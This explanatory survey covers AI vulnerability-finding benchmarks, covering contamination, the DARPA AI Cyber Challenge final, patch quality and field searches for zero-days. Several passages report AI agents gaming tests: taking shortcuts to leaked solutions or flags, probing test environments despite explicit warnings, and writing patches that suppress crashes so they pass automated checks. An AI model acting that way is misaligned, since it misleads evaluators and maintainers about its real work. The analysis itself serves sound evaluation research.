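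*DistDebug-Bench* (2026) asks agents to diagnose bugs in distributed systems, programs that run across several computers. Its automatic check for retrieved fixes initially flagged 28.3% of GPT-5.4's attempts, but only 1.1% after the researchers deleted later changes from the version history. Some task descriptions also revealed part of the answer, as 54 of 120 bug reports contained the exact name of a file or function that the agent was supposed to identify.

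CTF tasks can leak more simply, if the flag is somewhere the agent can read it without an attack. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) traced the origin of flags in 1,435 attempts by six recent models on four benchmarks, including Cybench and InterCode-CTF. Two AI models classified each run, and security researchers checked a sample. Of the 1,056 flags the agents recovered, 72.9% followed an attack visible in the transcript, and human reviewers accepted another 10.9% as worked out by reasoning. The remaining 16.2% had neither a visible attack nor reasoning that the reviewers accepted.

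Among the unsupported flags, 151 were directly exposed in the task and 17 came from memory or an outside source. For these puzzles, careless test design appears to have inflated scores more than training data did. Transcripts can't reveal every case of memorisation, though, because a model that remembers the right method and carries out the attack leaves much the same record as one that worked the method out.

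### Old puzzles and live competitions

During a live competition, nobody has published solutions yet. Lee and colleagues entered agents in five online CTFs in 2025, using an intermediary program that let several agents share one team account. The program passed on only the first correct answer to each puzzle, so the agents worked independently without distorting the scoreboard. They also ran the same three models and two scaffolds on NYU CTF Bench, whose puzzles date from 2017 to 2023.

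With up to three attempts per puzzle, the average success rate was 14.4% on the old puzzles and 6.3% on the live ones. Part of the gap may be due to a difference in difficulty. Ratings from CTFtime, a site that tracks competitions, suggest that the two sets were roughly comparable, but the ratings apply to whole events and are a poor guide to individual puzzles. Lee and colleagues call their result indicative and do not claim to have separated difficulty from contamination.

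GPT-4.1 ranked first of the three models on both sets, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Scores on old puzzles may therefore overstate what models can do but still rank them correctly. Results from Milner and colleagues give some reason to doubt that inflated scores still rank models correctly. When they rescored their six models, counting only flags backed by an executed attack, every model's score fell by 17% to 23%, and the rank correlation between the original and corrected orders was only 0.60.

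### Remedies and their costs

Blocking the web and deleting a repository's later history are the most obvious fixes, but they make the test less like real work, in which researchers constantly search for information. An easier option is to tell the agent not to look for solutions. In the Cybench experiment, a plain prohibition reduced the share of successes involving shortcuts from 37.1% to 14.7%, and a detailed warning that shortcuts would count as failure reduced it to 5.9%. Eight models took successful shortcuts despite the warning, and more of the attempts involved probing the test environment. None of these measures removes what a model learned in training.

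Using only recent tasks reduces contamination from training data for a while. Cybench drew on competitions from 2022 to 2024 for this reason, though each new model has a later training cutoff. Designers can keep replacing old tasks, but this leads to small samples and scores that are hard to compare between editions. Live competitions also limit testing because they end, and Lee and colleagues could not repeat their runs often enough to calculate reliable confidence intervals.

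Newly written bugs have no published records or patches. The organisers of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge planted new flaws in real software, and the security company XBOW commissioned 104 original puzzles and kept them confidential until their release. XBOW also embedded a "canary", a distinctive string that helps to detect whether the puzzles later enter a model's training data. However, Shi and colleagues argue in *SWE-Test* that artificial bugs rarely match the structure and depth of real ones. Private code, such as the Windows code Microsoft used to test its system, can contain real bugs without public answers, but outsiders cannot rerun the test.

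SWE-Test instead uses tasks whose solutions nobody has published. Shi and colleagues fuzzed real C and C++ programs until an input reached a new "branch", one of the alternative paths a program can take when it checks a condition. The agent gets the source code and the branch's location, and must write an input that makes the program take that path. The original input, which is hidden from the agent, proves that the task is possible. There are 60 such tasks from 16 programs.

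The agent works from the code alone in one version, while in the other it can check how close its input came and try again. Seven models running in the same scaffold averaged 19.3% without this feedback and 36.4% with it. The best, Qwen3.8-Max, scored 50.0% and 55.0%, respectively. Even with feedback, agents more often reached the right function but didn't meet the condition than missed the function entirely.

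SWE-Test's main limitation is that reaching a branch is only part of finding a vulnerability. The code there may be sound, so an agent can score well without recognising any flaws. A project's public sample files might also happen to reach the branch. Because all seven models came from Chinese developers, the results don't show how the Anthropic and OpenAI models near the top of CyberGym would perform. SWE-Test partly makes up for the narrow task with separate 12-hour runs, which found 13 distinct confirmed bugs in six programs.

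### Contaminated scores and real ability

It is tempting to conclude that if scores are contaminated, real ability must be lower. How much lower depends on the score. Suppose usable answers have leaked for a share *m* of the tasks, and the agent solves a share *p* of tasks without a leak. If the leaked tasks are no easier than the rest, the score is

*s* = *m* + (1 − *m*)*p*

In the CTFusion comparison, the score was 14.4% on old puzzles and 6.3% on live ones. If both sets were equally difficult, a leak affecting 8.6% of the old puzzles would explain the gap, more than doubling the score. The same leak would raise a strong system's score much less. A system that scored 83.1% with the leak would still solve 81.5% of clean tasks, because it could have solved most of the leaked ones anyway.

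Leaked answers would have to cover about 79% of CyberGym's tasks to explain, on their own, the rise in the best single-model score from 17.9% to 83.1%. The leakage rates above are all far lower, although nobody measured them on CyberGym. This simple estimate also leaves out cases where a remembered patch helps without giving away the whole answer. Still, contamination seems much more likely to have added to the rise than to have caused all of it.

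An agent that takes a shortcut may not have needed it. In the experiment by Kouremetis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 Cybench puzzles when no rule prohibited shortcuts, but only 8 of those successes were clean. When the instructions prohibited shortcuts, it passed 20, all of them clean, so counting only the 8 earlier clean successes would have badly understated its ability. Across all the models, clean successes rose from 132 to 174 under the prohibition, even though the researchers had to exclude one model's results from that condition. Grok 4.3 was an exception, going from four successes, two of them clean, to one.

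A model cannot have memorised a zero-day it finds in the field, because the flaw has no public record, patch or write-up. The 34 zero-days that came out of the CyberGym project are therefore evidence of ability, since recalling leaked benchmark data could not have produced them.

Knowledge of old bugs can still help find new ones. Security researchers often use it for variant search, which means looking for cases that a fix missed and for the same mistake elsewhere in the program or in similar programs. They work from the same public records and patches that contaminate benchmarks. Remembering a patch that added a length check to one function inflates a model's score on a benchmark containing the original bug, but it also helps the model look for missing checks in other functions.

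CyberGym provides some indirect evidence that working from known bugs can uncover new ones. While trying to reproduce known vulnerabilities, agents produced 759 inputs that also crashed the patched versions. Of these, 35 still crashed the latest versions, and manual checks traced them to nine previously unknown vulnerabilities, which had been in the code for an average of at least 969 days. The agents weren't looking for variants, and the new flaws need not have resembled the ones they were given. The same runs also exposed the incomplete fixes mentioned earlier, which are closer to the target of a variant search. One of them still affected the latest version of its project.

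Whether a contaminated score misleads about real-world performance depends on what leaked. A copied flag is useless outside the test. Remembering a patch probably helps most on well-known open-source projects, because their histories are in the training data, and least on private code the model has never seen.

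## The 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The final of the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was part benchmark and part field search. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the two-year contest and announced the winners on 8 August 2025. The organisers planted new flaws in real open-source programs, so they knew most of the answers in advance. The competing systems were also free to find any real flaws that nobody knew about. The final therefore produced both a score and a count of real flaws found, from the same systems working on the same code.

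Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. They had access to the organisers' database and the code of all seven finalists. Some of the organisers and members of three teams, including the winners, helped write the paper, so it is not an independent account. The USENIX Security conference accepted it, but DARPA had not yet cleared the full competition data for release when they wrote it, so other researchers could not repeat the analysis.

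### Planted bugs in real code

The contestants built cyber reasoning systems, which find, prove and patch vulnerabilities without human help. DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge (2014–2016) tested such systems on simplified programs for a computer architecture invented for the contest. AIxCC used well-known open-source projects instead, including the data-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark, and gave the teams access to commercial language models. Of the 42 teams that entered, seven reached the final.

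Each finalist had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of model credits to spend over about 143 hours. The rules prohibited human interaction with the systems, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's description of its system, adds that internet access during the rounds was limited to approved models and the resources needed to build the systems.

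The systems therefore could not search the web for solutions. Experts also wrote most of the planted flaws by hand, modelling them on past vulnerabilities, to avoid contamination from training data. A few of the flaws counted as planted were real ones that the organisers came across while preparing the challenges.

The scored part of the final had 48 challenges based on 24 projects, which ranged from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. The challenges contained 63 planted flaws, 40 in C programs and 23 in Java programs. In 16 challenges, the system had to search a whole project. In the other 32, it received a set of code changes and had to find any flaw they introduced. The sets of changes that contained a planted flaw were 163 to 1,407 lines long, which narrowed the search considerably, much as the description does in a CyberGym task.

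Every scored challenge also came with ready-made fuzz targets, but in the search that found the OpenSSL bug, a language model had to write one.

The realism of the planted flaws is harder to judge. *AIxCC curl details* (2025), written by curl's maintainer, examines how the organisers inserted flaws into curl's code and calls them "perhaps even realistic". Many belonged to familiar classes, such as buffer overflows and unsafe handling of file paths. But Zhang and colleagues also mention backdoors labelled with a "flag", as in a capture-the-flag puzzle, and a system could fix these by deleting them.

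### Points for proofs, patches and accuracy

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| A PoC (the contest called it a "proof of vulnerability") | 1 to 2 |
| A patch | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on whether a warning from a code-analysis tool is valid | 0.5 to 1 |
| A "bundle" that links the submissions about the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

A patch earned three times as many points as a PoC because the organisers tried to reward systems for the work they would save a developer. Bundles could lose points because a report that links the wrong patch to a flaw wastes the developer's time. A PoC, patch or verdict earned full points if the system submitted it immediately and half points at the deadline.

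The organisers then reduced each system's points on a challenge according to the share *r* of its submissions there that were correct. The penalty was about 6% when half were correct and 13% when 40% were. Those examples fit the formula

multiplier = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

which makes the penalty at 90% accuracy only 0.01%. This was lenient by the standards of real software projects. A system could be wrong half the time and keep 94% of its points, whereas a maintainer who receives false reports has to spend time on each one.

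The organisers changed how they judged patches after the 2024 semifinal, where a system had to produce its own PoC before it could get credit for a patch. That rule disadvantaged systems that were good at fixing vulnerabilities but poor at finding them. In the final, the organisers tested each patch against the PoCs from every team. They also checked the submitted patches by hand after the contest, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on the winning team's patching agents.

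Under these rules, the total score is a poor measure of how well a system finds vulnerabilities. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won with 392.8 points, only 79.6 of them for PoCs.

### 54 planted bugs, out of 70 or 63

DARPA has published two sets of percentages for the same results. At the award ceremony, Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, reported that the systems had found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%). The corrected version of DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives 86% and 68%. The percentages rose only because the organisers recounted the planted flaws and found 63. ARPA-H, the health research agency that co-sponsored the contest, made the same correction in its statement *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's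 health care*.

DARPA also mislabels the 68% as a share of "the vulnerabilities identified". The 43 patched flaws are 68% of all 63 flaws, but 80% of the 54 that the systems found.

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 of 59 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 of 59 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
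| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 25 |

The share of planted flaws that the systems found rose from 37% in the semifinal to 86% in the final a year later, which is about a tenfold increase in the odds of finding one. This rise does not measure AI progress alone, because the two rounds were different tests. The semifinal used five projects, including the Linux kernel, and ran the systems in a constrained sandbox. The finalists had larger budgets, managed their own cloud machines and had three unscored practice rounds in which to repair their systems. They also had newer models. Without a set of flaws common to both rounds, it is impossible to tell how much each of these changes contributed.

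Both percentages also pool every team's results. A flaw counted as found if any system proved it, so 86% is the combined result of seven systems. No single system had more than 43 valid PoCs in the final, so the best one found at most 43 of the 63 planted flaws, or 68%. Those 43 probably include some real bugs as well as planted flaws. *Our Key Achievements*, by the fourth-placed team, FuzzingBrain, lists 28 vulnerabilities, including six zero-days, and the team also had exactly 28 valid PoCs in the competition data.

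### 18 real bugs, then 25

In August 2025, DARPA announced 18 real vulnerabilities, six in C projects and 12 in Java projects. One of the 18, in the Linux system software systemd, was no longer new because its maintainers had found and patched it in parallel. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 distinct zero-days, 10 in C and 15 in Java, across 10 projects. The count rose after the contest had ended, so the increase must come from sorting and checking results rather than from further searching. Deciding which crashes have separate causes can take months, and an early count may merge several flaws into one or leave out those still under review.

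Adding up the teams' totals can't verify the figure, because different systems often found the same bug. For example, other teams also found four of FuzzingBrain's six zero-days.

The real bugs were less varied and perhaps less serious than the total suggests. More than half came from two Java libraries that process documents. Most of the Java bugs made a program run out of memory or stack space, which can crash it but doesn't normally let an attacker take it over. The systems patched 12 of the 25 real bugs (48%) and 68% of the planted flaws. DARPA had earlier counted 11 patches for real bugs, none of them in C.

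Between the semifinal and the final, the number of real bugs found per project rose about fivefold, from one across five projects to 25 across 24, while the share of planted flaws found slightly more than doubled. This appears to fit the "outran" column of the earlier comparison by rate, but the evidence is weak because the semifinal figure rests on a single bug, in the much-tested SQLite. For the final, the organisers also brought some projects into OSS-Fuzz for the first time, and code that has had little fuzzing is likely to contain more bugs that are easy to find.

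### What ordinary fuzzing could find

A high score on planted bugs could come from AI or from the fuzzing that all seven systems also used. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues ran a conventional fuzzer, without a language model, on the fuzz targets that led to planted bugs. Each target got 16 processor cores for up to six hours. They repeated the experiment three times and counted a bug if any run found it. The runs used 8,906 processor-hours in total.

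Fuzzing found 34 of the 63 planted flaws (54%), including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Java programs often need inputs with a more complex structure, and several of the Java flaws caused endless loops or exhausted memory, which fuzzers handle badly. The organisers deliberately made some of the C flaws easy to trigger because they wanted those challenges to test patching and the sorting of duplicates.

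The finalists' systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, 8 in C and 14 in Java. Subtracting these from DARPA's total of 54 gives the rest of the table:

| | Fuzzer found it | Fuzzer missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one system found it | 32 | 22 | 54 |
| No system found it | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Total | 34 | 29 | 63 |

The 22 out of 29 in the middle column (76%) is better evidence of what AI contributed than the headline 86%. It is an estimate, because a longer run or a different fuzzer might have found more. But the experiment also gave fuzzing advantages that the contestants didn't have, since fuzzing ran only on targets known to lead to a flaw and didn't share the machines with other work.

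Of the 22 flaws, 15 were in challenges that supplied a set of code changes. The language models could read the changes, work out what had gone wrong and write an input to trigger it. Two systems also used conventional "directed" fuzzing, which steers inputs towards a chosen part of the code, but it did not lead them to any flaws in these challenges that the other systems missed. Other flaws could be triggered only by inputs that random generation rarely produces, such as those with a compressed section, a particular text pattern or a valid document format. A model can learn the format from the source code and write a short program that produces a suitable file.

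The seven flaws that neither approach found included two in curl that required several encryption or encoding steps in a row, where a model's small errors accumulate. Most of the others were endless loops and memory problems in the PDF library PDFBox. These flaws looked similar from the outside, so the systems tended to discard new ones as duplicates. Once a fuzzer had hit an easy flaw, it also kept hitting that one and never reached the deeper ones.

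### Reliability and the ranking

| Team | Final score | Valid PoCs | Correct patches | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 of 37 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 of 24 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 of 63 | $31,800 |
| FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 of 60 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 of 11 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 of 4 | $39,800 |
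| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 of 3 | $7,800 |

The ranking mostly reflects which systems kept running. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive at first, but their scores stopped rising partway through. Zhang and colleagues think the likely cause was a Wireshark challenge that filled about one terabyte of disk space when compiled. Lacrosse submitted more than 1,200 proofs of concept for a single flaw, and its central scheduler later ran out of memory and never recovered.

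42-b3yond-6ug had almost as many valid PoCs as the winner, Team Atlanta, but came sixth, largely because it lost most of its patch points to a bug in its submission software. Team Atlanta's system also had a failure, silently failing on every Java challenge based on one document library. The team said its greatest challenge was balancing innovation with stability.

Trail of Bits finished second, 8.7 points ahead of Theori, because of the accuracy penalty. Theori had more points before the penalty, which reduced its score by 16.3 points.

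Smaller mismatches also turned successes into failures. One flaw in systemd crashed the program only on the second run. The organisers ran each PoC 100 times by default, but systems that ran theirs only once discarded it as not working. In another project, five overflows were so close together in one function that some systems treated them as a single bug.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system using only the basic fuzzing and patching methods from their own experiments would have finished in the top three if it had run reliably. A low score in the final is therefore weak evidence that a team's methods were poor. Likewise, a real-world search that finds nothing may have failed because of a mundane problem such as a full disk.

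The contest results also don't match the benchmark scores of the time well. Carney lists o4-mini among the models Team Atlanta used most, but it had solved less than 3% of the tasks in the CyberGym paper. The difference came from the fuzzers, the specialised software around the models and the amount of computing used.

### Patches that passed the tests

The seven systems submitted 202 patches that counted towards accuracy, and 99 were correct. Theori and FuzzingBrain produced 89 of the 103 incorrect patches, mostly in bursts on one or two challenges. The other five systems together got 65 of 79 right (82%).

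Zhang and colleagues also tested two general patching agents outside the contest to see how far automatic checks can be trusted. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and MultiRetrieval, a simple agent from Team Atlanta's system. Both agents received a working PoC and a crash report for each of the 63 flaws. The automatic checks tested whether the patched program compiled, no longer crashed on the PoC and still passed its functional tests. Two experts then read the patches that had passed.

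In laboratory tests, the experts rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches (38%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%). The best contest systems did better. Team Atlanta got 16% of its patches wrong, and Trail of Bits got 21% wrong. Shellphish had no incorrect patches, but it submitted only 11. Part of the reason may be that it fuzzed the patched program for five minutes before submitting anything.

Many of the rejected patches suppressed the crash without fixing its cause. For flaws that made a program loop forever, patches commonly made the mistake of adding a fixed limit on the number of repetitions. Some patches changed the program's behaviour in ways its tests didn't cover. After one such patch, an image library produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Others created new bugs, such as a memory leak.

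These results are relevant to every benchmark that checks patches by running a PoC and the project's own tests, including CyberGym-E2E. If a similar share of CyberGym-E2E's accepted patches is faulty, its scores overstate how often models fixed the flaw. That share may well differ, because CyberGym-E2E tests newer models on real bugs.

Expert review was also the slow part, taking one person-week for each agent's patches. Generating the patches cost $120 in model use for Claude Code and $222 for MultiRetrieval. None of the published figures for the contest's cost include the expert review.

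### What $152 paid for

DARPA announced that the systems spent an average of about $152 per competition task. It compared this with bug bounties, which companies pay for reported flaws and which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Carney defines the figure more precisely as the average cost of one successful PoC, patch, verdict or bundle. A single vulnerability could yield all four, and up to seven teams could earn credit for it.

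The total cost was about $359,000, with $82,000 spent on model use and the rest on cloud computing. At $152 per success, that implies about 2,360 successes. But after removing duplicates, Zhang and colleagues count only 590 submissions across all four categories, including incorrect ones. Duplicates probably explain much of the difference, and Lacrosse's 1,200 PoCs for one flaw might alone account for half of the 2,360.

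| $359,000 divided by | Number | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Successes implied by DARPA's figure | about 2,360 | $152 |
| Submissions without duplicates | 590 | about $610 |
| Distinct planted flaws found | 54 | about $6,600 |
| Distinct planted flaws patched | 43 | about $8,300 |
| Planted and real flaws found | 79 | about $4,500 |

A bounty pays for a distinct vulnerability, so $6,600 is a much fairer comparison than $152. It overestimates what one system would cost to run, because seven teams were paying to find many of the same bugs. Team Atlanta spent about $2,400 for each valid PoC and Theori about $940, including patching. The teams also had little reason to economise, because they were spending an allowance that did not affect their scores.

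However, all these figures leave out the two years of development, and DARPA (2024) put the contest's total prize money at $29.5 million. They also come from code known to contain flaws, whereas much of the cost of a real-world search can be spent on code that turns out to have none.

### The systems after the contest

DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open-source software. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, found that all seven were still largely unusable outside their original teams because each depended on competition cloud infrastructure that no longer existed. They built a framework that can run such systems on ordinary machines, moved Team Atlanta's system to it, and found 10 previously unknown bugs in eight projects, including three of high severity.

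DARPA also set aside $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real software. According to Cybersecurity Dive, by the time the scheme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux, SQLite and the data store Redis. DARPA paid out $830,000, an average of $10,000 per vulnerability, although the outlet describes $10,000 as the maximum per project.

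The 83 finds are more than three times the 25 from the final, but the systems had changed since then. They had produced data for a scoring program in the contest, and afterwards they had to write reports that a maintainer could read. They also had to handle a wider range of inputs and look for flaws that nobody had planted. Teams could choose their targets, subject to DARPA's review, and had about seven months instead of six days. Trail of Bits built a new system to analyse the software inside medical devices, and some members of Team Atlanta later helped build Microsoft's MDASH.

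OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, credits Team Atlanta with using the new framework to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects. Maintainers had by then fixed nine and confirmed eight more, leaving eight neither fixed nor confirmed. Team 42-b3yond-6ug found 12 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and related components, and 10 in other programs. Some of these vulnerabilities may be among the 83, so the team totals can't be added to that figure.

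Operators of critical infrastructure, whom DARPA had hoped to help, have been slow to take up the technology. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that his company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some thought their own security staff were sufficient, and others were interested but couldn't get permission.

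## Studies that test the same agents on known and unknown bugs

The AI Cyber Challenge compared seven complete systems, each with its own models, tools and engineering faults, so its results can't show whether a higher-scoring model finds more real bugs. A more direct test runs the same models on a benchmark and then on current software, keeping everything else as similar as possible. Only a few studies come close to this design, and the best known compares just two models.

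### CyberGym's search of 431 projects

After scoring models on CyberGym's known vulnerabilities, Wang and colleagues had two of the models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, look for new vulnerabilities. The targets were the latest versions of 431 projects covered by OSS-Fuzz, which together contain 1,748 programs that an agent could test. As in level 0 of the benchmark, the models had to produce a crash without being given a description of any flaw. Researchers then examined the crashes to decide which had separate causes and which were already public.

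| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym score, level 1 | 9.4% | 22.0% | 2.3 |
| Crashes in the search | 16 | 56 | 3.5 |
| Confirmed zero-days | 7 | 22 | 3.1 |

The search found 25 distinct zero-days, four of which both models found. The higher-scoring model found 3.1 times as many as the other, a larger lead than it had on the benchmark. The counts are small, though, and a rough 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 1.3 to 7. The number of zero-days found may therefore have grown more slowly than the benchmark score, at the same pace, or much faster.

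GPT-5 scored 22.0% on the 300-task subset with high reasoning, the setting Wang and colleagues used for the search. With minimal reasoning, it scored 7.7%, less than GPT-4.1. Someone using the minimal-reasoning ranking to predict the search results would have picked the wrong model.

Wang and colleagues conclude that CyberGym is a reliable proxy for the ability to find real vulnerabilities. That would require a strong correlation across models between benchmark scores and the number of real vulnerabilities found, but two models are too few to establish one. Unless there is a tie, a correlation calculated from two points is always 1 or −1. Even if the two measures were unrelated, the higher-scoring model would find more vulnerabilities half the time.

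The search does support the narrower claim that GPT-5 with high reasoning was better than GPT-4.1 at this task. GPT-5 found 18 zero-days that GPT-4.1 missed, while GPT-4.1 found three that GPT-5 missed. A split that uneven is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Benchmark scores also poorly predict how many new bugs an agent will find. At level 0, GPT-4.1 reproduced the intended vulnerability in 3.5% of tasks. In the search for new vulnerabilities, it found seven in 1,748 programs, or about one per 250. Each benchmark task contains a known vulnerability, but many current programs may have none that the agent can find, partly because OSS-Fuzz already tests them continuously.

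The new bugs were also mostly of types that are rare in the benchmark. Across the whole CyberGym project, 13 of the 34 zero-days were null-pointer dereferences, where a program tries to use an empty memory reference. Another 11 were stack overflows, which typically happen when deeply nested input makes a program run out of memory for its function calls. Both usually crash a program without giving an attacker control of it. Together they make up 71% of the zero-days, but only eight of the benchmark's 1,507 tasks are labelled as null-pointer dereferences and none as this type of stack overflow. About half the benchmark consists of out-of-bounds reads and writes, which account for only seven of the zero-days.

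Part of this difference comes from the tools. The search relied on AddressSanitizer, which doesn't detect the use of uninitialised memory, and 287 benchmark tasks (19%) involve that kind of error. Agents may also find it easier to write a deeply nested file than to work out the exact conditions for an out-of-bounds write.

By the time Wang and colleagues wrote up the results, developers had patched 10 of the 34 zero-days, and four had received CVEs.

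### Why the paper's total rose from 15 to 34

An early version of the CyberGym paper reported 15 zero-days, and the version Wang and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026 reports 34. Most of the increase comes from adding GPT-5.

The early version counted 17 vulnerabilities. Agents trying to reproduce known bugs triggered nine of them by accident, and GPT-4.1's search found the other eight. Two of the 17 were already public, which left 15. For the later version, the researchers added GPT-5's search and checked more outputs from the benchmark runs. The new total consists of nine accidental finds and 25 from the search. GPT-4.1's search now accounts for seven zero-days instead of eight vulnerabilities, probably because one of the eight was already public.

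The later version's introduction mentions 10 accidental zero-days and 17 incomplete patches, but the totals in its abstract imply 9 and 18. Both pairs add up to 27, so the researchers may have moved one finding from the first group to the second.

### A zero-day that earned no points

Agents also found unknown flaws by accident in a test of attacks on web applications. In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six combinations of model and agent software on 15 real applications. In the hardest setting, the agent received only the application's web address and had to find and exploit as many flaws as it could.

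The researchers knew of 110 flaws in these applications: 56 were public, 36 were ones they had added themselves, and 18 were undisclosed zero-days. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex agent, exploited an average of 16.1% of the flaws per attempt and 28.2% in at least one of three attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code scored 14.5% and 26.4%, while Kimi 2.6 came last at 3.0% and 8.2%. These scores combine all three kinds of flaw, so they don't show how much harder the undisclosed ones were.

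Some agents also found real flaws that were not on the list, including a zero-day in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images with AI. The flaw allowed an attacker to write files that the program should have protected. The grading software credited only attacks that matched a listed flaw, so these finds did not affect the score, even though they were the results most like discoveries in the field.

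One unplanned find is weak evidence that an agent could reliably make more. GPT-5.5 exploited 31 of the listed flaws, but only 17 of them in more than one of its three attempts. It failed mostly because it didn't reach the right part of the application. It detected 35% of flaws two interactions away from the starting page but only 11% of those six away. Telling the agents which addresses were vulnerable raised success rates by up to 22 percentage points.

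### Windows components without source code

CyberGym gives agents the source code, but companies usually ship commercial software as compiled machine code, which is much harder to read. Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026) studied such "commercial off-the-shelf" (COTS) software in *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*. Their system, SLYP, reconstructs approximate source code from a Windows component, looks for flaws in it, and writes a program to trigger each suspected flaw. A debugger checks whether the component crashed.

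The benchmark consists of 20 Windows components that run with high privileges but accept requests from ordinary programs. Together, they contain 64 vulnerable functions that such requests can reach.

| System | Vulnerable functions found | Cases proved with a crash |
|---|---|---|
| SLYP | 64 of 64 | 67.5% |
| Codex, default tools | 61 of 64 | None |
| Claude Code, default tools | 49 of 64 | None |

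A conventional code analyser found at most 35 of the functions and raised many false alarms. Codex was almost as good as SLYP at finding flaws but couldn't prove any of them. The general-purpose agents became competitive at proving flaws too once they had SLYP's tools for exploring and debugging the components, so their earlier poor results had more to do with missing tools than with the models.

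SLYP also found 39 zero-days in Windows, 31 in system services and eight in kernel drivers. Of these, 23 had received CVEs, and the finds had earned $203,000 in bounties. CVEs and bounties are stronger evidence than a count of crashes, because someone outside the research team had to accept the finds. But Lee and colleagues credit all 39 to SLYP, so we can't tell from the field result whether the benchmark's ranking of agents would hold in a real search. SLYP's benchmark score was also perfect, so an improved version couldn't score higher.

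### The same tasks in 2025 and 2026

Forescout, a security company, gave models the same four small tasks in 2025 and 2026. The models had to find the vulnerability in a short piece of code in two tasks and write a working exploit in the other two. In 2025, 55% of the models failed at finding vulnerabilities and 93% failed at writing exploits. In 2026, none failed at finding vulnerabilities, and half wrote at least one working exploit without help.

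The fall from 55% to zero overstates the progress, because Forescout tested very different groups of models in 2025 and 2026. The 50 models in the 2025 group included "underground" models advertised to criminals, which did badly. The eight in the 2026 group were successors to the previous year's better models and some newer ones with good results on other benchmarks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* obscures this difference by giving the number tested as 50. Forescout also switched from questioning models by hand to running them as agents with access to tools.

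A fairer comparison uses only the five model families for which Forescout lists results from both years: Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's models, DeepSeek and Qwen. None of the five got both vulnerability-finding tasks fully right in 2025, and two got both wrong. All five got both right in 2026. The improvement is clear, but it rests on two short code samples from a public dataset, and the change to agents may account for some of it.

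All eight newer models passed the finding tasks, so Forescout added a harder test to distinguish between them. It used OpenNDS, software that runs the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks. Forescout's researchers had previously found vulnerabilities in an old version by hand. They removed some of the easier ones and asked each model five times to find a critical flaw that would let a remote attacker run code.

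| Model | Simple tasks passed, out of 4 | Successful OpenNDS runs, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 3 | 1 |
| GLM-5 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 2 (refused the others) | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 2 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2 | 0 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.34, and it falls to zero without Opus 4.6. Eight models are too few to rule out a real relationship, but passing the simple tasks didn't guarantee success on a real program. Kimi K2.5 tied for first on the simple tasks but produced a false positive in every OpenNDS run.

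Of the 40 runs, five succeeded, seven wrongly concluded that there was no such flaw, and 28 counted as false positives. At least one of the 28 described a real vulnerability, but it could only crash the program, and Forescout had asked for a more serious one. A user without a way to check the reports would have received far more wrong answers than right ones.

### Four new bugs in OpenNDS

One of Opus 4.6's successful runs found a vulnerability that Forescout didn't know about. The bug was still present in the latest version, and Forescout's researchers had missed it in their earlier manual review.

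Forescout found two more vulnerabilities with RAPTOR, an open-source set of Claude Code agents that investigates warnings from conventional code-analysis tools. RAPTOR started with 72 warnings about the latest version of OpenNDS and dismissed 66 as false positives. Another agent tested the remaining six on a running copy and rejected four. The last two were real, a buffer overflow and a set of memory leaks. RAPTOR missed the flaw that Opus 4.6 had found, because the analysis tools couldn't follow data between OpenNDS's C code and its shell scripts. Forescout then wrote extra rules for this kind of connection and found the fourth vulnerability.

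These four finds show that current models can contribute to real discoveries, but the finds can't be added to the model comparison because only the first came from a test run on all eight models. The others depended on analysis tools, extra agents and rules written by Forescout's staff.

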